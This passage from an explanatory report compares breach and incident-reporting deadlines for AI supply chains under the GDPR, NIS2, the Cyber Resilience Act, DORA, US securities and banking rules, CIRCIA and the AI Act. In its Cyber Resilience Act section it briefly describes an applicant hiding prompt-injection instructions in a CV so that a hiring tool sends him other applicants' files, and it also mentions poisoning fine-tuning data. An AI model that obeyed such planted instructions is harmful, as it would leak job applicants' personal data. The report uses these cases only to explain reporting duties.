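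The missing date matters for any users in the EU. OpenAI was probably the controller for these account records, since it chose to measure traffic on its own site, and Mixpanel was its processor. If OpenAI first had reasonable certainty of a breach on 25 November, its 72 hours ended on 28 November. If Mixpanel had told OpenAI on 10 November that OpenAI's data were among those taken, the period would have ended on 13 November, twelve days before OpenAI saw the dataset, and OpenAI would have had to file a first report with rough numbers. A message saying only that Mixpanel was investigating might have been too vague to start the 72 hours, but OpenAI would still have had to follow it up promptly. OpenAI's post does not mention a report to any data-protection authority.

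For most API customers, the chain of notifications probably went no further. The dataset might have included their staff, who might receive convincing phishing emails, but it did not include their users' prompts. If Mixpanel had recorded prompts, many of those customers would have been controllers for the contents, and each would have had to decide whether to report the breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

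In November, SecurityWeek quoted OpenAI as saying that users of ChatGPT and its other products "were not impacted". In December, OpenAI corrected its public notice to add that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API site. OpenAI said it had identified and notified these users in the original round of messages. If that is right, they received correct information directly. But the public notice remained wrong for 23 days, and anyone who missed the email and read the news would have thought they were unaffected.

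### Health data and state laws in the United States

The US has no general federal deadline for reporting breaches of personal data. For health data, the federal privacy rule applies to hospitals and other "covered entities" and to their "business associates". Business associates are suppliers that handle patients' information for covered entities. A company that sells a hospital an AI note-taker is normally a business associate, and so is the model developer if it processes the notes.

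A model developer adds a third 60-day limit to the vendor's and the hospital's. If neither supplier is its customer's agent and all three take the full 60 days, patients could wait 180 days for notice, although a regulator might well find that delay unreasonable.

The federal health department may learn of a breach much later than the patients do. The hospital must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the department when it tells the patients, but it can report smaller ones annually, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year. If a hospital discovered in early January 2026 that its vendor had exposed 400 patients' notes, the department might not find out until 1 March 2027. Under the GDPR, a hospital would have 72 hours to report the same breach to its data protection authority.

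Every state also has its own breach law, and which one applies generally depends on where the affected person lives. California, Colorado, Florida, New York and Washington allow 30 days to notify residents, Ohio allows 45 and Texas allows 60. California's limit took effect in January 2026. Many other states require notice without unreasonable delay but set no specific number of days. A company with customers nationwide usually has to plan for 30 days.

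Some US states are more exact than the GDPR about how soon a supplier must notify its customer of a breach. Florida and Oregon give a company that holds data for another company at most ten days, and California requires the notice "immediately" after discovery. But state laws usually cover a narrower range of data, such as a name combined with a social security number, a driving-licence number or the login details for a bank account. The names, email addresses and browser details in the Mixpanel dataset are plainly personal data under the GDPR, but they would probably not have triggered most state laws. A leaked prompt log is harder to classify because users type all sorts of things into prompts, and the company may have to search the whole log to find out which state laws apply.

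### The EU's proposal for 96 hours

The 72-hour limit is still the law in December 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A separate omnibus amending the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data proposal has not passed. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted in November that no obligation had changed yet. A company that adopted the longer period today could file late, as the security company Bright Defense warns in *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

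The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position keeps the Commission's deadline and threshold but changes where companies would file.

| | Law now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to tell the authority | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
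| Threshold | Any risk, unless it is unlikely | High risk | High risk |
| Where to file | The data-protection authority | One EU entry point, run by the cybersecurity agency ENISA | One entry point in each member state |

The extra day would give a controller more time to check what its supplier has told it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the longer period and the higher threshold in February 2026. According to Bright Defense, they expected the changes to greatly reduce paperwork without reducing protection.

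But the extra day would apply only to the last step, the customer's report to the regulator, and the long delays often come earlier. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission's proposal leaves the processor's duty unchanged, so a supplier would still have no fixed number of hours in which to notify its customer. In the Mixpanel case, OpenAI waited sixteen days for the data, and a 96-hour limit would have moved its own deadline from 28 November to 29 November.

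Raising the threshold would probably have a greater effect. A controller would have to notify the authority only of a breach likely to put people at high risk. That is already the test for notifying the people affected, so the controller could make one assessment instead of two. The EDPB would also draw up a common list of situations that count as high risk. Under the new test, OpenAI might not have had to report the Mixpanel theft to an authority, since the data were mostly contact and browser details.

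The higher threshold would remove many trivial filings, but it could also hide a supplier's failure. Suppose an AI vendor exposes a few low-risk records from each of 300 customers. Today many of the customers would have to report, and the authority could see from their reports that they shared a vendor. Under the higher threshold perhaps none would, and the GDPR doesn't require the vendor, as a processor, to notify the authority. A cybersecurity law might require the vendor to report, but only if the incident met that law's own threshold.

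The Council has also proposed that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, should not count as personal data for an outside company that can't identify the people. KIberblick adds that the GDPR would still cover anyone who processes data on another's behalf. A model developer acting as a processor therefore couldn't justify not reporting a theft by saying that the vendor had removed the applicants' names.

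### The dispute over a single entry point

The Commission wants companies to report once, through ENISA's entry point, which would pass the information to every authority that needs it. The entry point would take reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws, including DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for financial companies. According to an estimate in a presentation circulated in the Council of the EU, this would halve reporting costs and save about €41.5 million a year across 160,000 organisations under NIS2. That is only about €260 each, but the estimate leaves out savings under the other laws.

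France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed a single EU portal for incident notifications in March 2026. Their paper, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, argues that national response teams help the victims of an attack as well as collecting reports, and that companies trust them. Most organisations operate in only one or a few member states and would gain little from an EU portal. A central store of incident reports would also attract attackers, and its failure could disrupt reporting across the EU. The six countries wanted to align deadlines, templates and definitions first, and proposed that ENISA run a website to direct companies to the right national authority.

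The security objection is serious because early reports can describe weaknesses that a company hasn't yet fixed. But a website of links would leave a company with as many forms to complete as before. The Council's position goes somewhat further. It supplements the national entry points with an EU information point and provisions on cross-border notices, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Denmark told the other member states that it would have preferred a stronger mandate for simplification.

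Neither version would merge the deadlines. A bank could send one form about the stolen CVs and still have to meet DORA's limit of four hours from classifying an incident as major, or NIS2's 24 hours if that law applied. Taylor Wessing's list of the laws that the Commission's entry point would cover also omits the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, asks legislators in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) to add the Act, require a single template and fix the fragmented timelines. These changes would probably help AI companies more than the extra 24 hours, since one failure can be both a data breach and a serious incident.

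Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not breach deadlines. Negotiations between the Council, Parliament and the Commission can begin once Parliament has agreed its position. Members are aiming for a vote in February 2027, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*. That date may slip, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in December that a split in the largest political group had paused Parliament's talks.

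Under the Commission's proposal, the GDPR changes, including the new deadline, would apply only once the entry point is running. That would be 18 months after the law enters into force, or up to 24 months if testing shows that the system isn't ready. If the law kept that timing and entered into force at the end of 2027, the 72-hour deadline for controllers would remain until at least mid-2029.

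## Reporting a security incident under cybersecurity law

The GDPR applies only when an incident involves personal data. It may not apply when an intruder copies a model's weights, or plants hidden code in the hiring tool without opening any CVs. Cybersecurity law covers such cases because it protects systems and services as well as the data in them. A company's duties under it depend on its type of business rather than on whether it develops, sells or deploys the AI. Cloud hosts, software makers, banks and listed companies have separate rules, so one intrusion can require each of them to report to a different authority.

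### Cloud hosts and service providers under NIS2

NIS2 covers a list of sectors, including energy, transport, health care and digital infrastructure. It generally exempts small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. The list includes cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers (companies that run or maintain other companies' IT systems), so the host in the hiring example is normally covered.

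The list doesn't mention model developers, but the directive treats software delivered over the internet as a form of cloud computing. A developer that sells access to its model through an API may therefore count as a cloud provider, and so may a vendor that sells the hiring tool as an online service. The definition requires a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which describes a large model API fairly well.

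An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. For cloud and managed service providers, the Commission set more exact thresholds in a 2024 regulation. Any one of these is enough:

- The service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- For more than an hour, the service is limited for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller.
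- A suspected malicious act compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data.
- The direct financial loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

The first threshold is low. If a bad update takes a cloud provider's model service offline for 40 minutes, the provider has to report the outage even though there was no attack. It doesn't have to report outages for planned maintenance.

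The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, mainly stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attack. The final report is due one month after that notification. If the incident is still ongoing then, the organisation sends a progress report and files the final report within a month of finishing its response.

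These reports go to the national authority or to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a national team that also helps victims. If an incident is likely to harm the service customers receive, NIS2 also requires notifying them "where appropriate" and without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in hours. The CSIRT can therefore learn of the host's incident within a day, before the vendor whose product runs on the host's servers hears about it.

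### Software makers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. These duties also cover products that were already on the market. They fall on the manufacturer, the company that sells a product under its own name, which for the hiring tool is the vendor.

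Two kinds of event trigger a report. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which is a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident, which is one that affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or that could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems.

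Suppose an applicant uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in his CV that make the hiring tool send him other applicants' files. The weakness in how the tool handles text is probably an actively exploited vulnerability, even though nobody has broken into a server. If a researcher demonstrates the same weakness in an authorised test, there is nothing to report because there is no malicious actor. An intruder who puts malicious code on the vendor's update server has caused a severe incident, even if no customer has installed the update yet.

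The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, of becoming aware of a reportable event. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment. The EDPB uses the same phrase for personal-data breaches, so a vendor can run one assessment for both laws. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the early warning need only indicate that a reportable event has happened and name the member states where the product is available.

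The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after what ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls "a corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. Prompt injection in AI products has no complete fix, but a filter that blocks the known attack, or advice to switch off a feature, is probably a mitigating measure and would start the 14 days. Until the vendor has such a measure, the final report on the vulnerability has no due date.

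A vendor's duty to report also depends on when it learned of an attack. According to ENISA, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a vulnerability if it knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If it learns of the exploitation after that date, it has to report the vulnerability, even if the flaw itself is older.

### When AI software is a "product with digital elements"

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network. An AI application that a bank installs on its own computers qualifies. A service that runs on someone else's servers counts only as part of such a product. The product must be unable to perform one of its functions without the service, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the service's software or had it developed under its responsibility.

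Most vendors that rent a model meet the first condition but not the second. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which describes the Commission's draft guidance, explains that the second condition covers software built solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications. A general-purpose online service from another company normally doesn't qualify, and who operates the servers day to day makes little difference.

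| How the AI reaches the customer | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The bank installs the vendor's hiring tool, which contains a downloaded model | Yes, including the model |
| The bank installs the tool, which calls another company's general-purpose model | The tool, but normally not the model |
| A developer offers a phone app that depends on its own hosted model | The app, and probably the model behind it |
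| The bank uses the tool only through a web browser | Normally not, though NIS2 may apply |
| The AI is part of a medical device under EU medical-device law | No |

This Act can therefore cover the same servers for one company but not for another. If an intruder breaks into a developer's model servers, the developer may have to report a severe incident affecting its own phone app. A vendor whose tool calls the same model may have nothing to report under the Act, even though its customers face much the same risk.

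A model that the developer has adapted for a single vendor is harder to classify. The vendor specified the adaptation and no one else uses it, which suggests that the model is part of the vendor's product. But almost all of the model existed before the vendor ordered the adaptation. The vendor should settle this question with the developer before an incident, since the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to do so afterwards.

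### Telling the component's maker and the users

Article 13 of the Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation where appropriate. The reporting duty also covers open-source components, so a vendor that finds a flaw in a free library must tell the volunteers who maintain it.

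This duty has no deadline in hours. It doesn't apply until 11 December 2027 because only the reporting rules in Article 14 started early. It probably won't cover a general-purpose model that the vendor reaches through an API, since that model is normally not part of the product. A vendor that discovers a prompt injection weakness in such a model can tell the developer, but for now only a contract would require it to.

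Telling the component's maker doesn't replace the vendor's own report. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's cybersecurity authority, NCSC Ireland, the maker of the final product must report an exploited flaw in a third-party component once it confirms that its product is affected. If attackers have used the flaw only against other companies' products, the vendor probably doesn't have to file yet. Authorities may still receive dozens of reports about one popular library, which could help them see how far an attack has spread.

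The second duty is already in force. After becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the manufacturer must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how they can limit the damage. Again there is no fixed number of hours, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the national CSIRT may tell the users itself. Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers should decide whom to tell according to the risk, rather than disclose the problem publicly. This makes sense when a flaw has no fix, because a public notice would also inform other attackers.

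In the hiring example, the user is the bank. The applicants don't use the tool, so this duty doesn't require anyone to notify them. They would have to rely on the GDPR for notice if the attack exposed their data.

### ENISA's reporting platform since September

A manufacturer files once, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, with the CSIRT of the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. The report normally reaches ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The CSIRT can delay this step for security reasons, but that doesn't give the manufacturer more time. The platform is separate from the EU entry point that the Commission has proposed for data breaches and other incidents.

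ENISA's Single Reporting Platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), ENISA had published the web address only the day before. The platform launched without voluntary reporting, an automated connection for companies' own systems or a field for when a company became aware of the problem. cyberresilienceact.eu also found that one ENISA document that day let a company file ten reports before a CSIRT had verified its representative, while another allowed twenty. ENISA's FAQ, updated on 15 October, gives the limit as twenty.

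The platform's countdown is a more serious problem. As ENISA described it in October, the platform sets the deadline for the 72-hour notification at 48 hours after the company submits its early warning, which is correct only if the company submits the warning exactly 24 hours after becoming aware. A vendor that sends the warning after two hours would see a deadline of hour 50 and could appear overdue 22 hours too soon. If it sends the warning late, at hour 30, it would see a deadline of hour 78, six hours after the legal limit. ENISA has acknowledged that the deadline can appear too early and plans to calculate it from awareness instead. Until then, companies should track the 72 hours from awareness themselves.

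Staff have to type each report into the website, which was available only in English in October. Each person who files needs a personal EU account with two-step login. Colleagues can see and update each other's submitted reports but not their drafts, so an engineer who starts a report at night should submit it or copy the text elsewhere before handing over. ENISA advises companies to register on the platform only when they have something to report, because this saves the CSIRTs work. Registration takes a few minutes if the person already has an EU account, so a vendor should create several accounts in advance.

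If the platform is down, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait and file when it is back online. They can contact their CSIRT in the meantime, but that doesn't count as the official report. NCSC Ireland accepts emergency emails only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. The Act does not expressly extend the deadline for an outage, so a company should save evidence of any failed attempt to file.

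ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, and the documentation was still being updated to match, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page. There are no public figures on how many reports manufacturers have filed or how many were late. ENISA must publish its first report on trends by September 2028.

### Banks and other financial companies under DORA

EU banks report cybersecurity incidents to their financial supervisor under DORA instead of NIS2. So do insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other regulated financial businesses.

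An incident must be reported if it is "major", which means that it affects critical services and either involves malicious access to systems that could lead to data loss or meets at least two further thresholds. These thresholds include affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service, causing more than two hours of downtime for a system that supports a critical function, affecting at least two member states, and costing more than €100,000.

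The theft of the CVs might not qualify as a major incident. Recruitment is probably not a critical function for a bank, and the intruder broke into the developer's systems rather than the bank's. If the intruder used a stolen password to enter the bank's network, the incident could quickly become major. A three-hour failure of an AI model that screens card payments for fraud could also be major if it held up payments for enough customers.

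A bank must submit the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A bank that takes six hours to classify an incident must therefore file by hour ten, and one that takes 22 hours must file by hour 24. If an incident looks minor at first and the bank reclassifies it as major after the first 24 hours, the bank has four hours from the reclassification to file.

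The second report is due within 72 hours of the first notification. Under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act the 72 hours run from awareness, so a bank could have up to 96 hours after learning of an incident, while its cloud host has 72. The final report is due one month after the second. Some smaller financial companies can wait until noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, but banks can't do this for the first two reports.

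DORA doesn't require the vendor or the developer to report to the bank's supervisor. The bank can pay a supplier to file the report but remains responsible for it. The bank may be unable to classify an incident until the vendor tells it how many customers are affected and whether anyone took data. DORA therefore requires certain terms in the bank's contracts with its technology suppliers.

### The US securities filing

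Once a company listed in the US decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to file a public form, the 8-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Morrison Foerster, the form covers the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

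The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a listed bank may have to disclose a break-in at its cloud host or model developer if the effect on the bank is material. A developer or vendor without listed shares has no duty to file. Foreign companies listed in the US disclose material incidents on a different form, the 6-K, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) explains.

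Follow-up filings have no fixed schedule, but a company that initially lacks some of the required information must file an amendment within four business days of obtaining it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*. River Financial Corp, for example, filed its first notice on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times. *Cybersecurity Incidents* contrasts River Financial's filings with those of Upbound Group, which voluntarily disclosed incidents that it considered "not material" and promised to reassess them.

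Because the filings are public, a vendor or deployer might learn of a supplier's incident from a filing before the supplier notifies them directly. But suppliers write these filings for investors and may not name the affected product or explain what its users should do.

In April 2026, five trade associations representing banks and other financial companies asked the SEC to rescind the requirement or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The industry had already petitioned the SEC to rescind it, arguing among other things that early publicity can help attackers while the company is still responding. That objection to public notices during an attack is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to private notices from a supplier to its customers.

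### The 36-hour rule for US banks

US banking regulators have a separate rule, in force since 2022. A bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The incident must have actually harmed a system or the information in it. It must also have materially disrupted services to a large part of the bank's customers, or threatened a major business line or the country's financial stability, or be reasonably likely to do so. The regulators don't require a specific form or any follow-up report.

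The rule places a separate duty on companies that provide certain services to banks, such as data processing. A provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible when it determines that an incident has materially disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. It must contact the person the bank has designated or, if there is none, the bank's chief executive and chief information officer. The rule doesn't require the provider to notify the regulator.

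This duty works better in short supply chains than in long ones. If an attack disables a vendor's loan-processing tool for five hours, the vendor must tell its bank customers. But if the attack hits the developer of the tool's underlying model, the developer may know only the vendor. The rule requires notice to affected bank customers, and the vendor is not a bank, so whether the developer must notify the vendor probably depends on their contract.

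The four-hour threshold also excludes thefts that don't disrupt the service. For example, a provider may not have to report an intruder who copies prompts for a month without slowing the service under cybersecurity law, although data-breach law may still require notice.

### The unfinished CIRCIA rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will create a broader US duty to report. Covered companies will have to notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of making any ransom payment. They will also have to update the agency promptly if they learn substantial new facts. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *US Cybersecurity Agency Proposes Regulation to Require Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), they must keep the related records for at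 least two years.

None of this applies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024. At the time, the Congressional Research Service expected a final rule in 2025 that would take effect in 2026 (*CIRCIA*, 2024). CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other organisations can do so voluntarily.

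The proposal would cover roughly 316,000 organisations, mostly larger companies in sectors such as energy, finance, health care and information technology. It would also require them to report an intrusion if the attacker got in through a compromised cloud provider or another supplier. A hospital, for example, might have to report a break-in that began at its AI vendor.

The final version could be narrower. Many companies asked CISA for a smaller scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, September 2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. But the text sent to the White House isn't public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (the law firm Wiley,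 2026) notes that it is unclear how much CISA changed. AI companies can prepare for the two time limits, though they don't yet know for sure who must meet them.

### When the model fails without an attack

All of these laws concern compromised systems or data, so if a model update skews the hiring tool's shortlists, the bank, the vendor and the developer would probably not have to report it under any of them.

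An outage can be reportable even if no attacker caused it, as in the examples of the cloud provider's bad update and the failed fraud model. But a system that stays available and keeps its data intact can still give harmful answers, and cybersecurity law barely covers such answers.

Whether an incident must be reported under cybersecurity law can depend on its cause. If the same skewed shortlists had resulted from someone secretly corrupting the data that the vendor used to adapt the model, that would be an attack on the integrity of the system, and the vendor might have to report it within 24 hours. The bank's recruiters would see identical shortlists in both cases, so the vendor's security staff should look early at any sudden change in the model's behaviour.

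The table compares the deadlines. Under the EU laws, "second" and "final" refer to the later stages of a staged report.

| Law | Who in an AI chain | Trigger | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Cloud hosts, managed service providers and many hospitals; possibly developers and vendors with online services | Significant incident | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the second |
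| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerabilities | Makers of AI software products, often the vendor | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incidents | The same companies | Severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the second |
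| DORA | Banks and other financial companies | Major incident | 4 hours from classification, normally at most 24 from awareness | 72 hours after the first | One month after the second |
| US securities rule | Companies with listed shares | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days from the decision that it is material | Amendment within 4 business days of obtaining missing facts | None |
| US banking rule, banks | Banks | Serious disruption, actual or likely | 36 hours from determination | None | None |
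| US banking rule, suppliers | Companies that provide covered services to banks | Disruption of 4 hours or more, actual or likely | As soon as possible, to the bank | None | None |
| CIRCIA, incidents (not yet in force) | Critical-infrastructure companies, scope not final | Qualifying cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Prompt updates | No fixed date |
| CIRCIA, ransoms (not yet in force) | The same companies | Ransom payment | 24 hours from payment | Prompt updates | No fixed date |

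## Reporting harm from a high-risk AI system in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act is the main EU reporting rule for harm that involves no attack or data leak, such as the skewed shortlists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, if that kind of product needs an outside assessment before sale. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that only improves convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules would therefore cover software that controls a lift's brakes, but normally not software that reduces its electricity use.

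Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III of the Act. These are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan.

A provider can exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, so a tool that scores job applicants doesn't qualify. A vendor that wrongly claims the exemption will probably not report incidents with the product, because it believes Article 73 doesn't apply.

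A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone follows its bad medical advice, so Article 73 wouldn't require a report even if that person ended up in hospital.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, and Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

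Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because Chapter IX kept its original date, but it covers no systems yet because no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for the reporting duty, which is correct in practice, although the Act reaches that result indirectly. A vendor that learns of a serious harm today has nothing to file under Article 73, and its customer has no duty under Article 26(5) to tell the vendor about the harm. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) gives the same December 2027 date for a related duty on deployers.

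Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without taking on the new duties until it makes a significant change to that design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

The same update that skews the hiring tool's shortlists could also bring the tool under Article 73 if switching to a new model counts as a significant change. It probably should count, since the model does the ranking, but the regulation has no specific test for software that changes every few months.

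### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, and Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, listed the guidance among the Commission's plans for 2026. But the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December, and Latvijas Banka still listed only the draft after the EU had changed the dates. The draft's interpretations may therefore still change.

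The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The draft addresses some of this criticism, but it isn't binding and is unfinished in places. Several lists end in a blank, and a sentence on when a provider should contact the body that assessed its system breaks off at the colon. The 2026 amendments have also made the draft's treatment of machinery out of date.

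### The four harms

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets the four harms that make an incident serious as follows:

| Harm in Article 3(49) | What the draft guidance includes |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Life-threatening injury, a new or longer hospital stay, impairment of a body function, serious psychological illness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Loss of patient records that nobody can restore, or of a power substation that takes years to replace |
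| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by gender or ethnicity |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that is no longer usable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price; contamination or disruption of ecosystems |

The word "irreversible" excludes most outages. If an AI system that balances an electricity grid blacks out a city for six hours, the disruption is serious but probably reversible. The provider would have to report it only if it caused another of the harms, such as the death of a patient on a ventilator. If the provider can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, under the draft guidance it should still file a first report.

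The Act doesn't require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious or large in scale. The draft guidance adds that condition because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The condition is a sensible filter, but it works badly in a supply chain. A bank that rejected twelve older applicants may not consider that a large-scale infringement. The vendor might find the same pattern at 80 customers, but only if those customers report their small cases to it.

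### When the AI system counts as the cause

An incident or malfunction of the system must lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". Under the draft guidance, it is a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it. The incident or malfunction can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, or performance worse than the provider's technical documentation states.

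The AI system is still linked to the harm when a human makes a decision in between. In one of the draft's examples, a doctor misdiagnoses a patient because the system analysed a scan incorrectly. In another, a company considers only the applicants who passed the AI's first check. The bank's recruiters also made the final choices themselves, but only from the tool's shortlists.

The draft excludes harm caused by "unexpected errors" by the user but includes misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A recruiter who loads the wrong job description has probably made an unexpected error. If recruiters stop reading the rejected CVs because the tool is usually right, the vendor should have foreseen it. Many cases will fall between these two, and the vendor has to decide whether to report them. Because the vendor has an interest in blaming its customer, the customer has good reason to inform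 the authority as well.

### Two days or fifteen

A "widespread infringement" must be reported within two days, the same limit as for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The usual limit is 15 days, or 10 after a death. Broadly, an infringement is widespread if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the responsible company is based. It is also widespread if the same company harms such interests in at least three member states at the same time. Under the draft guidance, the infringement must also be a serious incident.

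The two-day limit could therefore become the usual one for discrimination by online products. If vendors have to report only large-scale infringements, many of those they report will involve a product with customers in several countries. It would be risky for a vendor to take 15 days on the argument that biased hiring doesn't harm a "collective" interest. The draft's own examples of such interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, but age bias also affects a whole group of applicants.

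The vendor must file a report in every member state where the incident occurred. If it doesn't know the location, the draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business. If a system produced skewed shortlists in six countries, the vendor might have to file six reports within two days.

Under the 2026 amendments, providers report to the AI Office instead if the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first case has exceptions, including AI in products and in critical infrastructure. A model developer that sold its own hiring tool would file one report, while the vendor in the example, which rents its model, could have to file six. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which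 may not be where the applicants live.

### The investigation and the authority's seven days

A provider can submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets no deadline for completing it. The Code of Practice's fixed deadlines for updates and final reports don't apply here because they concern general-purpose models.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs among the alterations to consider.

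Under this rule, the vendor can still switch back to the old model, which is the obvious way to protect the next applicants. It must inform the authorities first but doesn't have to wait for permission. It can announce the switch in its first report and make it immediately afterwards, as long as it keeps the faulty configuration and the logs.

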